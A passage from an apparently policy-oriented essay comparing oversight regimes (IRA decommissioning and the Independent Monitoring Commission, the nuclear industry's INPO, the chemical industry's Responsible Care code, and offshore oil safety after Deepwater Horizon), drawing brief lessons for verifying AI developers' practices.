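The two governments set up the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning in 1997 to oversee the disposal of weapons. Its chairman was John de Chastelain, a retired Canadian general who had served with Mitchell on the earlier body. Mitchell's group had already worked out the terms on which armed groups might cooperate:

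- Nobody would face prosecution for possessing weapons handed in, or for information given in the process.
- The police could not test the weapons for links to old crimes.
- A group could destroy its own weapons, provided the commission was satisfied.
- The procedure should not look like a surrender.

The IRA arranged each event. The commissioners watched its members put weapons "beyond use" and recorded what they saw. De Chastelain then announced that the event had happened, but did not disclose the quantities, the method or the location.

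The IRA disposed of weapons in October 2001, April 2002 and October 2003. Unionists could not tell whether it had destroyed a tenth of its arsenal or most of it. Before the third disposal, their leader, David Trimble, was ready to restore the power-sharing government, which London had suspended a year earlier. But de Chastelain could give few details at a press conference afterward, and Trimble called off the deal within hours. A year later Ian Paisley, whose Democratic Unionist Party had overtaken Trimble's, demanded photographs. The IRA refused, calling the demand an attempt to humiliate it, and another deal fell through.

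In September 2005 de Chastelain announced that the IRA had put all its arms beyond use. His team had compared what it saw with the British and Irish security forces' estimates of the arsenal. This time two clergymen also watched, Alec Reid, a Catholic priest, and Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland. They said publicly that they had no doubt the arms were beyond use. Their evidence mattered because they were not officials, and because many unionists could more easily believe Good, a Protestant minister, than a general sworn to secrecy. Paisley rejected both witnesses because the IRA had approved the choice.

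Neither the clergymen nor the commissioners could see any weapons the IRA had chosen not to bring. The only check on that was a comparison with official estimates, which was no more reliable than the estimates themselves. A few months later the Independent Monitoring Commission disclosed reports that some weapons remained. In April 2006 it concluded that local members had kept them against their leaders' instructions, and that the amount was insignificant compared with what the IRA had destroyed. De Chastelain's team had reported the IRA leadership's carefully worded claim to have disposed of the arms "under its control".

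According to 4NI's *Last Decommissioning Report Published* (2011), de Chastelain's commission never gave the governments a list of weapons, even in its last report, and the province's unionist first minister criticised the omission. The secrecy did persuade other groups to give up weapons. The main loyalist groups did so between June 2009 and February 2010, when the amnesty expired, so the prospect of prosecution may also have hurried them.

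An AI developer would face the same two difficulties if it let an inspector confirm how it had trained a model without showing the method to rivals. The rivals would have to trust the inspector, and the inspector would need some independent way to know that the developer had not hidden a second model.

### Four commissioners without a chair

By 2003 the argument had moved from the paramilitaries' weapons to their behaviour. The IRA and the loyalists had mostly stopped attacking soldiers and police, but they still robbed, extorted and maimed people in their own districts, and cited their ceasefires when criticised. In November the British and Irish governments signed a treaty creating the Independent Monitoring Commission, which began formal work in January 2004 and described its methods at length in its closing report (2011).

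It had four members:

| Member | Background | Who named him |
|---|---|---|
| John Alderdice | Psychiatrist, former leader of the Alliance Party | British government |
| John Grieve | Former head of London's anti-terrorist police | British government |
| Joe Brosnan | Former head of the Irish justice department | Irish government |
| Dick Kerr | Former deputy director of the CIA | United States, for appointment by both governments |

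The four monitors had no chairman, so nobody could claim that a Briton or an Irishman ran the body. All of them served to the end, and they never issued a minority report. The parties they watched had no seats on the body, whereas parties did sit on South Africa's peace committees. The monitoring cost about £6.2 million over seven years.

The treaty required the commissioners to report on paramilitary activity every six months and the governments to publish each report. Neither could postpone it. The commissioners could also report at any other time. They considered the timetable one of their main strengths, because a group that misbehaved knew they would return to the subject.

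The commissioners also monitored the British Army's two-year programme of withdrawal, which began after the IRA declared an end to its campaign in 2005. The number of troops fell from just over 14,100 in 2004 to 4,275 in 2007, and the watchtowers near the border came down. The commissioners doubted that they had sped up the withdrawal, but their inspections gave republicans independent confirmation that the British state was keeping its commitments.

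The monitors got most of their information about paramilitaries from secret briefings by police and intelligence services on both sides of the border, and from meetings with hundreds of other people, including victims, clergy, journalists, former prisoners and senior paramilitaries. They lacked the inside access that embedded evaluators have, so they checked each source's account against others. Like diplomats, they had legal immunity, and courts in Belfast and London upheld their right to keep their sources secret. They told informants that they would not even confirm that a meeting had taken place.

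The hardest task was deciding when to blame an organisation for a crime by one of its members. In October 2005 they published the questions they used, as an aid to judgment and not a formula. They looked at how close the culprit was to the group, from active member through loose associate to someone who falsely claimed to belong. They also looked at what the leaders had done:

- ordered or authorised the crime
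- let local commanders decide such things for themselves
- given no order, but adopted the crime or shielded the culprits afterwards
- played no part, because the member was acting for his own gain
- had nothing to do with it, because another group had borrowed their name

Under the test, leaders who gave no order could still be responsible for a crime if they protected the men who committed it. The test also did not blame a group for every crime by a former member. In 1998 the governments had simply expected Sinn Féin to answer for the whole republican movement.

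The commissioners used words such as "believed", "satisfied" and "convinced" to show how certain they were. In their first report they wrongly attributed the murder of Michael O'Hare to paramilitaries, and in their third they corrected this and apologised. It is the only mistaken finding they admitted, though outsiders could not check for others without seeing the intelligence.

The monitors could recommend penalties but not impose them. The British minister for Northern Ireland decided whether to act, and the province's elected Assembly could have done so if it had been sitting. This separated the jobs of establishing the facts and deciding the penalties, which one government had combined in 1998. The separation was incomplete because the monitors who established the facts also proposed the penalties.

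### From an abduction to a bank robbery

In February 2004 a gang abducted Bobby Tohill, a republican opponent of the IRA, from a Belfast bar. The governments asked the commissioners to investigate and to bring forward their first report, which appeared in April. The commissioners backed the police view that the IRA was responsible, and found that some senior members of Sinn Féin were also senior members of the IRA (Irish Examiner, *Top SF members also in IRA, says report*). They recommended that the British government cut public money for Sinn Féin and, because of its ties to the UVF, for the Progressive Unionist Party, and the government did so. If the Assembly had been sitting, they would have proposed measures up to exclusion from office.

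The monitors' findings did not always get attention. In November 2004 the monitors attributed a large robbery to the IRA, but nobody asked them about it. Sinn Féin was negotiating a return to government, and the other parties were presumably reluctant to interrupt the talks.

On 20 December 2004 a gang took hostage the families of two employees of the Northern Bank in Belfast and made the men help it steal £26.5 million. The commissioners produced a special report on their own initiative, published on 10 February 2005. They concluded that the IRA had planned and carried out the robbery and that Sinn Féin had to bear its share of responsibility, according to the government summary in Hansard (2005), the record of the British parliament. Brosnan indicated that he would resign if the allegations proved wrong, according to *Senior SF members implicated in raid, says report* in The Irish Times.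 That gave the public a reason to think he believed the allegations.

The commissioners wrote that senior members of Sinn Féin had helped to approve the robberies, a narrower finding than in some headlines. According to police and republican sources in Breen's *Sinn Féin members authorised robberies*, those leaders had agreed to armed robberies in principle and may not have known the details of this one. Agreeing in principle would still make them responsible under the test above.

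On 22 February the British minister, Paul Murphy, extended the financial sanctions and announced a motion to remove the allowances of Sinn Féin's members of parliament, as The Irish Times' *British extend financial sanctions against SF* reported. The Commons approved the motion in March. Sinn Féin, which refused to take its seats in London, could absorb the loss, and a *Belfast Telegraph* editorial had already called the 2004 penalties largely symbolic.

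Sinn Féin still resented the cuts. It argued that the Belfast Agreement did not provide for such a commission, that the commissioners depended on hostile intelligence services, and that cutting the party's funds punished its voters. It took the British government and the commission to court in Belfast in 2004 and lost. In a second case, the High Court in London examined the commission's reports and in January 2007 upheld its methods, including its rule of publishing only conclusions in which it had confidence. The party still objected in 2011, when one of its Assembly members said that the body had existed only to give "political cover for anti-republican unionism", according to *Monitoring Commission will not be missed as final report heralds closure* (2011) in the republican movement's newspaper, *An Phoblacht*.

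The greater loss to Sinn Féin was political. Unionists would not govern with the party while the IRA remained active, and each critical report gave them another reason to refuse. When the commissioners visited the United States in March 2005, they found that Irish-Americans, long a source of support for Sinn Féin, believed them about the robbery. IRA members had murdered a Catholic, Robert McCartney, outside a Belfast bar weeks earlier, so the report was one of several pressures. In April Adams publicly urged the IRA to use only political means. In July the IRA announced the end of its campaign, and in September it completed its disarmament.

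### Did the reports build trust?

In February 2006 the commissioners recommended an end to the financial sanctions against both parties. By October they had concluded that the IRA was no longer engaged in terrorism and that it had dismantled the department that made its bombs. Talks at St Andrews in Scotland followed within days. Sinn Féin accepted the authority of the police in January 2007, and in May Paisley became first minister with Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, as his deputy.

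The commissioners thought restoring the government would have been "extremely difficult" without their reports, though they admitted they were the people least able to judge. The strongest part of their case is that they had blamed the IRA when it was guilty. If they had cleared it in 2004, unionists would have had little reason to listen when they cleared it in 2006. The British government could have vouched for the IRA, but unionists would have discounted its word because it wanted a deal.

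This argument depends on the commissioners' independence, which critics doubted. In 2004 Breidge Gadd complained in the *Irish News* that readers could not see how the commissioners got from their facts to their conclusions. Patrick Murphy argued in the same newspaper in 2008 that they were merely repeating what the intelligence agencies told them. The commissioners had many other sources, but they conceded that they could not have written reports of any depth without the police and intelligence material. Because every source was secret, readers could not check how broad the evidence was.

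The publication record gives the sceptics some support. CAIN's *Reports by the Independent Monitoring Commission (IMC)* shows that the governments requested extra reports in February 2006 and January 2007, when ministers needed evidence of progress by the IRA. But the governments could choose only the timing. The commissioners used the February 2006 report to disclose that the IRA might have kept some weapons, which was news ministers did not want.

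Violence did fall. The commissioners published these police figures for people hurt in paramilitary shootings and assaults, which do not include murders:

| Year | Hurt by loyalists | Hurt by republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 204 | 101 |
| 2004 | 163 | 64 |
| 2005 | 134 | 40 |
| 2006 | 58 | 27 |
| 2007 | 41 | 14 |
| 2008 | 31 | 25 |
| 2009 | 66 | 60 |
| 2010 | 46 | 48 |

The casualty total fell by 82 per cent from 2003 to 2007. The commission's work cannot explain the whole fall, because the total was already down by a quarter in 2004, when the commission had only just begun work. The later years are more informative, because casualties more than doubled in 2009 while the same four men were publishing the same kind of report twice a year.

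Much of that rise came from republicans who rejected the peace and had no party in government. Nobody could cut their funding or keep them out of office, so exposure did them little harm. The UDA was in a similar position because its party had dissolved in 2001. The reports seem to have worked best on the IRA, whose political allies wanted ministerial posts and could get them only if their rivals believed the IRA had changed.

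Even a damning report did not always lead to punishment. In 2010 the commissioners blamed the UVF's leaders for the public murder of Bobby Moffett on Belfast's Shankill Road but advised against sanctions, and the British government agreed. The commissioners wanted to keep in place the leaders who were steering the UVF away from violence. The *Irish News* asked why any paramilitary should now fear a report about drug dealing if nothing happened after a murder.

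### After the monitor closed

The governments wound up the commission in March 2011, judging its work complete. In 2015 police said that IRA members had been involved in one of two murders in Belfast, and the resulting dispute nearly brought down the power-sharing government. There was no longer a standing monitor, so ministers ordered a single assessment, published that October. It found that the IRA still existed in a much reduced form and kept its ruling Army Council, which the Independent Monitoring Commission had described in 2008 as no longer functioning. The two findings are compatible, since a council can exist without functioning, but unionists read them very differently.

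The governments then created the Independent Reporting Commission, which since 2017 has reported on progress towards ending paramilitary activity and on the authorities' measures against it. Its *Eighth Report* (2025), published in December, noted that 2024/25 was the first financial year without a security-related death since records began in 1969. Violent crime with paramilitary links had also declined. The commissioners still called paramilitarism a live and serious threat. They warned that paramilitaries had worsened anti-immigrant unrest and encouraged young people to take part, according to The Irish Times' *Paramilitaries ‘exacerbating’ anti-immigrant unrest in North* (2025).

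In October 2026 Fleur Ravensbergen, whom the governments had asked to study how the remaining groups might disband, recommended that an independent body with a fixed lifespan manage the process and that the groups receive no financial rewards (The Irish Times, *Paramilitaries should receive no financial rewards for disbanding, report says*, 2026). She had spoken to people in confidence and named no group. Jon Burrows, the Ulster Unionist leader, replied that nobody could disband organisations without an honest assessment of them, and asked for the first published review of the IRA since 2015 (4NI, *Burrows Seeks New Security Review Of Provisional IRA And Paramilitary Groups*, 2026). The Independent Monitoring Commission had also promised its sources confidentiality, but it still named the groups it blamed.

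## Nuclear power and chemicals: two industry pacts after disasters

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, to inspect and grade every commercial reactor in the country. INPO shares its findings within the industry but not with the public, whereas Northern Ireland's monitors published their findings and kept their sources secret. INPO's criticism helped force out the president of a utility that ran its plant badly. A decade after INPO's founding, American chemical companies responded to the disaster at Bhopal, in India, with a code called Responsible Care, under which each company assessed itself. Their association expelled no members in the code's first decade, and members' plants polluted no less than comparable plants outside it.

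### A grade for every reactor

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Little radiation escaped, but the accident discredited every company that ran a reactor, and the utilities decided that year to police themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with legal authority to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States joined INPO and stayed in it, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). By 2007 it had 27 members, whose dues paid for most of its $81.6 million budget.

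INPO visits each plant about every two years. Its teams of 15 to 20 people include reactor operators and specialists from other utilities, who know from their own work where a plant is likely to cut corners. They test the control-room staff on a simulator, watch crews at work and compare what they see with performance objectives that INPO wrote with the industry. Many of these objectives are stricter than federal regulations. At the end, the utility's chief executive hears the findings in person, including impressions too subjective for the written report. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety).

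INPO gives the rating to the chief executive in private. But its president also shows the ratings to all the chief executives at their annual meeting, as Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book about INPO. An executive whose plant has a poor grade must then face peers who understand what it means and believe that an accident at his plant could close theirs.

The inspectors' honesty also depends on that belief. In 2006 the members lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, and about a third of INPO's technical staff were on loan for 18 to 24 months. A borrowed inspector may be tempted to be lenient with a plant whose staff could inspect his own the following year. He has less reason to be lenient if he thinks he would lose his job after a disaster there.

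Members may not show INPO's reports to outsiders or use them in lawsuits or for commercial advantage. This lets plant staff admit mistakes more freely, but people who live near a badly rated plant cannot find out its rating.

The secrecy has two exceptions. The first is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own together. NEIL's members have told INPO to let the insurer read their evaluation reports, which it checks for problems that could make a plant uninsurable. A good rating can also lower a plant's premium. The second is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can fine or close them. INPO encourages plants to let NRC staff read their reports on site. If INPO's inspectors find a defect that federal law requires the utility to report, INPO must make sure the NRC is told.

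If a member ignores INPO's findings, its president takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to the company's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Suspension would make it hard to get the insurance that federal rules require reactor owners to carry for cleanup after an accident. INPO had never suspended anyone by 2007. As with the power to cancel a large party's registration in South Africa, the threat may be frightening but hard to carry out, since closing a plant would hurt its customers and embarrass the whole industry.

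### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Rees used the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to show what INPO could do about a stubborn member. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, had plenty of warning, as INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted in a letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC. It gives this chronology:

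- **December 1984.** INPO found that performance was declining. Its evaluators told the chief executive that managers were unwilling to confront poor work.
- **December 1985.** INPO returned earlier than usual and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low".
- **April 1986.** After operators mishandled the rods that control the reactor, Pate met the company's two top executives privately.
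- **October 1986.** INPO evaluated the plant again, saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4.
- **31 March 1987.** The NRC ordered the plant to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift.

INPO had found the underlying weakness more than two years before the shutdown, but neither the 5 nor Pate's private warnings had got the company to fix it. The NRC had done little better. In June 1986 it fined Philadelphia Electric $200,000 over operators' errors and complained of complacency, but the plant kept running for another nine months.

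Neither set of inspectors discovered the sleeping. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them, and one crew kept an engineer out of the area around the controls. The engineers told management what was going on, and when nothing changed they went to the NRC. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be in a similar position. Peach Bottom suggests that they would see far more than a visiting team but would need someone outside the company to report to.

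The order to close the plant did not immediately change the company either. In September 1987 INPO rated Peach Bottom 5 again. Executives blamed the operators and denied that the trouble came from headquarters. Pate learned that the company's own investigation had produced about seven inches of interview records, which the chief operating officer strongly resisted showing to INPO. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts", and the company gave way. According to the interviews, operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room, and once everyone in the room had been asleep.

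In his letter, Pate called the conduct at Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. He said the company had punished the operators but held nobody at headquarters to account, and he urged the board to bring in senior managers from outside. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's other utility owners and the NRC's chairman. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert recorded that Austin resigned on 3 February, after the report became public, and that the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million. Joseph Paquette was the new chairman and chief executive by the time the company discussed restarting the plant with the NRC. The first reactor restarted in 1989, about two years after the closure.

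INPO diagnosed the problem, the NRC forced the company to shut the plant, and INPO's letter then helped to remove the man who had stood by while the problem grew. The letter was effective partly because the plant was already shut and losing money. Pate had made many of the same criticisms in 1985 and 1986, when the plant was still earning money, but the executives kept their jobs.

Pate also recommended less oversight than the company was planning. To satisfy the NRC, it intended to add quality inspectors, outside advisers and a larger review board, along with further groups to oversee them. Pate thought some of these measures were necessary but that together they were excessive. In his view, employees would take them as a sign that their own managers could not be trusted, and managers could leave problems for the overseers to find.

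### The record and Davis-Besse

American reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. INPO reported that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced running non-stop, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of what they had been.

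INPO does not deserve all the credit for this improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, equipment got better, and owners had their own reason to fix problems because a reactor that runs without interruption earns more money. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in industries with few companies, where nearly all of them adopt a code at once.

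The main counterexample came in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water. The acid had been corroding the lid for years, and the lining might have burst if the plant had kept running.

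INPO evaluated plants about every two years, so its teams must have been at Davis-Besse while the hole was growing. Yet INPO wrote in 2007 that no plant had received a 5 in more than a decade, so it never gave Davis-Besse the rating for plants whose safety margin had substantially shrunk. The NRC missed the hole too. In late 2001 it wanted the plant to stop for an inspection by the end of the year, but it let the owner wait until mid-February.

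INPO later called the episode a defining moment for the industry. It asked every plant to discuss the case with its managers and investigate any abnormal condition that staff could not explain. In 2003 it began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion, and by 2007 it reported that plants were finding damage before leaks occurred. INPO seems better at spreading the lesson of a near-disaster than at spotting one at a plant that appears well run. Its ratings depend on what a team can observe in a short visit, and Davis-Besse did not appear troubled in the way Peach Bottom had.

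### A code that companies marked themselves

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The following year a leak from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, raised fears of a similar disaster in the United States. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade association (now the American Chemistry Council), launched the Responsible Care code in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, noted that trade associations impose them mainly in industries the public distrusts. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990.

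Members accepted ten principles and six codes that together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, employees' health, accident prevention, transport, customers' use of the products, and emergency planning with neighbours. They required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* pointed out that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

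Each year, every member graded its own progress on a form, had its chief executive sign it and sent it to the association. Nobody checked the answers. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law may have made the association cautious, because courts can treat punishment by a group of rivals as an attempt to restrain trade.

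In 1996 the association added a voluntary review in which outsiders looked at a company's management systems but did not measure emissions or look for legal violations.

Supporters had a reasonable case for a gentle approach. Executives who meet regularly can shame a laggard without expelling him, and engineers can share ways to cut waste that also save money. Even companies that join only to look good might gradually pick up new habits. Economists were more sceptical. Companies with poor records gain the most from a respectable label, so they may rush to join, and members that nobody inspects can easily free ride.

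### Did members pollute less?

Researchers could test these competing predictions because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which published them from 1987. King and Lenox, two business-school researchers, used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

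Comparing plants fairly took several steps:

1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its danger, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. For the most toxic substances that is one pound and for isopropyl alcohol it is 5,000, so a pound of the first counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the second.
2. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit.
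3. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, and combined the scores of a company's plants into a score for the company.
4. They compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members, taking account of such things as company size and how dirty each company had been at the start.

Large companies, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than similar rivals were more likely to join, as the sceptics had predicted. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they concluded only that the code had not made members improve faster. The adjusted test was weak because it relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

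The whole industry had cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half. The decline sped up after 1990 mainly because of companies outside Responsible Care, which may have acted because the code drew critics' attention to them. An association citing the falling total as proof that its code worked would have been taking credit for other companies' efforts.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies that joined the code already differed from those that did not. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the code. That pressure would not itself clean up the Louisiana plant, so a change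 there after joining could be attributed to the code. This reasoning fails if a company copies cleaner technology from one plant to another, a risk they tested for.

The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the code. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so joining offset more than three years of that decline. An earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee, and found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent only in some calculations. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

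King and Lenox suggested that joining a safety code might make a company dirtier because membership worked as a smoke screen. It made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones, and a member that caused harm could tell a court that it had followed accepted practice. A more innocent explanation is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look worse by comparison.

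Responsible Care may have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66. The first method also found that process accidents and accidents linked to breaches of the code fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, more than the fall in all accidents. That is possible only if other accidents increased, so the first method's estimates deserve some suspicion. Still, both methods found a reduction, and the result makes sense. An explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts news coverage, whereas a steady release of chemicals harms mostly other people and attracts little.

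The code also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident hurt other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the companies had formed a new body to regulate themselves. If the code reassured the public while members polluted no less, members received an unearned benefit.

### What outside audits changed

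The association redesigned the code in 2002, partly because laws and regulations by then covered 75 per cent of its original activities, compared with 13 per cent in 1988. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the industry replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 the association required members to have accredited outside firms audit their headquarters and plants, as sceptics had asked. The first round was due by the end of 2007, and members needed new certificates every three years. They also had to publish environmental information.

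Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, ran a similar test on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

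These results do not rule out a small benefit from audits, which could be obscured by year-to-year variation. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft, also counted every member as certified from 2005, although some had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits, which would make a real effect look smaller. But emissions were falling at members' and non-members' plants alike, and the draft found no change in the gap between them.

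The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether it emitted less. A company with modest goals could pass. The outside auditors under the White House Accord will likewise assess each company's own controls.

### Why the nuclear pact was stronger

The two pacts differed in nearly every part of their design:

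| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | Responsible Care after 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | The company itself | Accredited auditing firms |
| **What they check** | How well the plant and its staff perform | Progress in adopting the listed practices | The company's management system |
| **Harshest penalty** | Suspension, which endangers the plant's insurance | Expulsion from the trade association | Expulsion from the trade association |
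| **Who else can step in** | The NRC, which can close a plant | Regulators, for breaches of the law only | Regulators, for breaches of the law only |

Many accounts start with shared fate. INPO attributes its members' commitment to the fact that what one utility does affects them all, which is what Rees meant by "hostages of each other". Chemical companies shared a fate too. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another, and Barnett and King found that investors' losses spread from one company to others. But the chemical companies' fates were less closely tied than the utilities' were. Another meltdown might have closed every American reactor, whereas the world was not going to stop buying chemicals. A diversified company such as General Electric could also make chemicals without the public thinking of it as a chemical company.

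Nuclear operators also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident at any one reactor causes damage beyond what its own insurance covers. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that this made the operators one another's insurers and so led them to found INPO. The timing does not quite fit, since Congress introduced the joint payments in 1975 and the companies founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident. The law may have given them the motive, which felt urgent once the accident showed that they might have to pay.

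Visibility explains less of the difference between the two pacts than it seems to. Nobody outside the industry can see INPO's ratings, while anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions. King and Lenox ranked thousands of plants using public data, and the chemical association could have done the same and confronted its worst polluters, but it had no plan for using the information. INPO assigned people to turn inspectors' findings into a grade, deliver it to a named executive and check later whether anything had changed.

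INPO also benefited from being small. Its members could fit into one room, while the chemical association had about 180 member companies, making everything from industrial gases to household bleach. Coverage may have mattered more than size. Every reactor owner belonged to INPO, but around nine in ten of the chemical companies in King and Lenox's sample did not belong to Responsible Care. A chemical company that found the code too demanding could leave and still sell its products.

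Utilities also risked little by being honest with one another. Most American power companies in 1979 had their own territories and sold electricity at state-regulated prices, so a utility that helped a neighbour run its reactor better lost nothing. In terms of the earlier model, the gain from cheating was small. INPO survived when some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, which suggests that a pact formed under weak competition can survive stronger competition, though it does not show that one could form during a race.

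Insurance looks like the strongest sanction in the nuclear pact because an uninsured plant cannot lawfully run, but it may work better at keeping members inside INPO than at punishing those that perform badly. In November 1984, Philadelphia Electric told INPO to send every evaluation report to its insurer, NEIL. INPO rated the company's Peach Bottom plant 5 after a December 1985 visit, and the plant ran until the NRC closed it in March 1987. Pate's long chronology mentions no step by NEIL in all that time. An insurer owned by its customers may be reluctant to close one of them.

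The regulator's role is clearer. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox concluded that INPO may have succeeded because it could rely on the threat of enforceable penalties. They also wrote that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. If they meant Peach Bottom, Pate's letter gives a different order of events, with the NRC acting on the engineers' reports ten months before he asked the company to share his. Either way, the executives at Peach Bottom changed course only after the government shut their plant.

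But the chemical industry also had regulators, and by 2002 most of the code's requirements were also law. The industry's code and its regulators were not connected, however. The association gave regulators no expert judgement of which members were careless, so inspectors had to find them from scratch. In nuclear power, the NRC's inspectors could read INPO's findings at the plant, and everyone at the annual meeting knew it.

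Later, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes tend to have pressure from regulators or campaigners, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can change the rules. Responsible Care gained impartial checks in 2005 and had always had forums. The results since then suggest that checks do little good when a company loses nothing it values by failing one.

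### A copy for offshore oil

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. President Obama appointed a commission, and two INPO officials were due to appear before it in August. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the commission might suggest a body like INPO for the oil industry, but only in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

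The offshore oil industry had never had an independent judge of safety. Its standards came mostly from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is also its main lobby in Washington. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) concluded that lobbying had compromised the API's work on standards. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had become the "lowest common denominator", meaning that almost any company could already meet them. The government then adopted many of them as regulations, so the regulations were weak too. For years the API had also resisted a rule that would have made every company run a full safety management system.

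The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, the rate of deaths per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The gap points to differences in the rules and habits under which crews worked. *Changing Business as Usual* also described two earlier BP accidents, an explosion at its Texas City refinery that killed 15 people in 2005 and a pipeline leak in Alaska the next year. Each time, investigators found that BP had watched for slips and minor injuries while neglecting equipment whose failure could cause a catastrophe. A monitor like INPO, which checks whether a company has acted on earlier findings, might have noticed the pattern.

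In its report, the commission therefore asked whether the industry could create a self-policing body like INPO "as a supplement to government oversight" (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*). It also called for an independent safety authority within the government. The commission insisted that the new industry body operate apart from the API, whose record of opposing regulation made it unfit for that role.

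It recognised that oil would be harder to organise than nuclear power. Oil companies compete for drilling rights and guard what they know about rocks and wells. They range from global giants to small independents, and competition law limits what they may agree among themselves. Responsibility on a rig is also divided among companies. On the Deepwater Horizon, BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed nine of the eleven men who died, and Halliburton supplied the cement that failed. An INPO-style grade works because one chief executive is responsible for it, whereas these three companies could have argued over whose it was.

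Oil also lacked the financial link. BP largely insured itself, so no outside insurer could have threatened to drop it, and drillers had no shared fund to pay for one another's accidents. Companies did share a fate for a time, because the government suspended deepwater drilling for months after the spill, for careful and careless companies alike. That pressure eased once the government lifted the ban.

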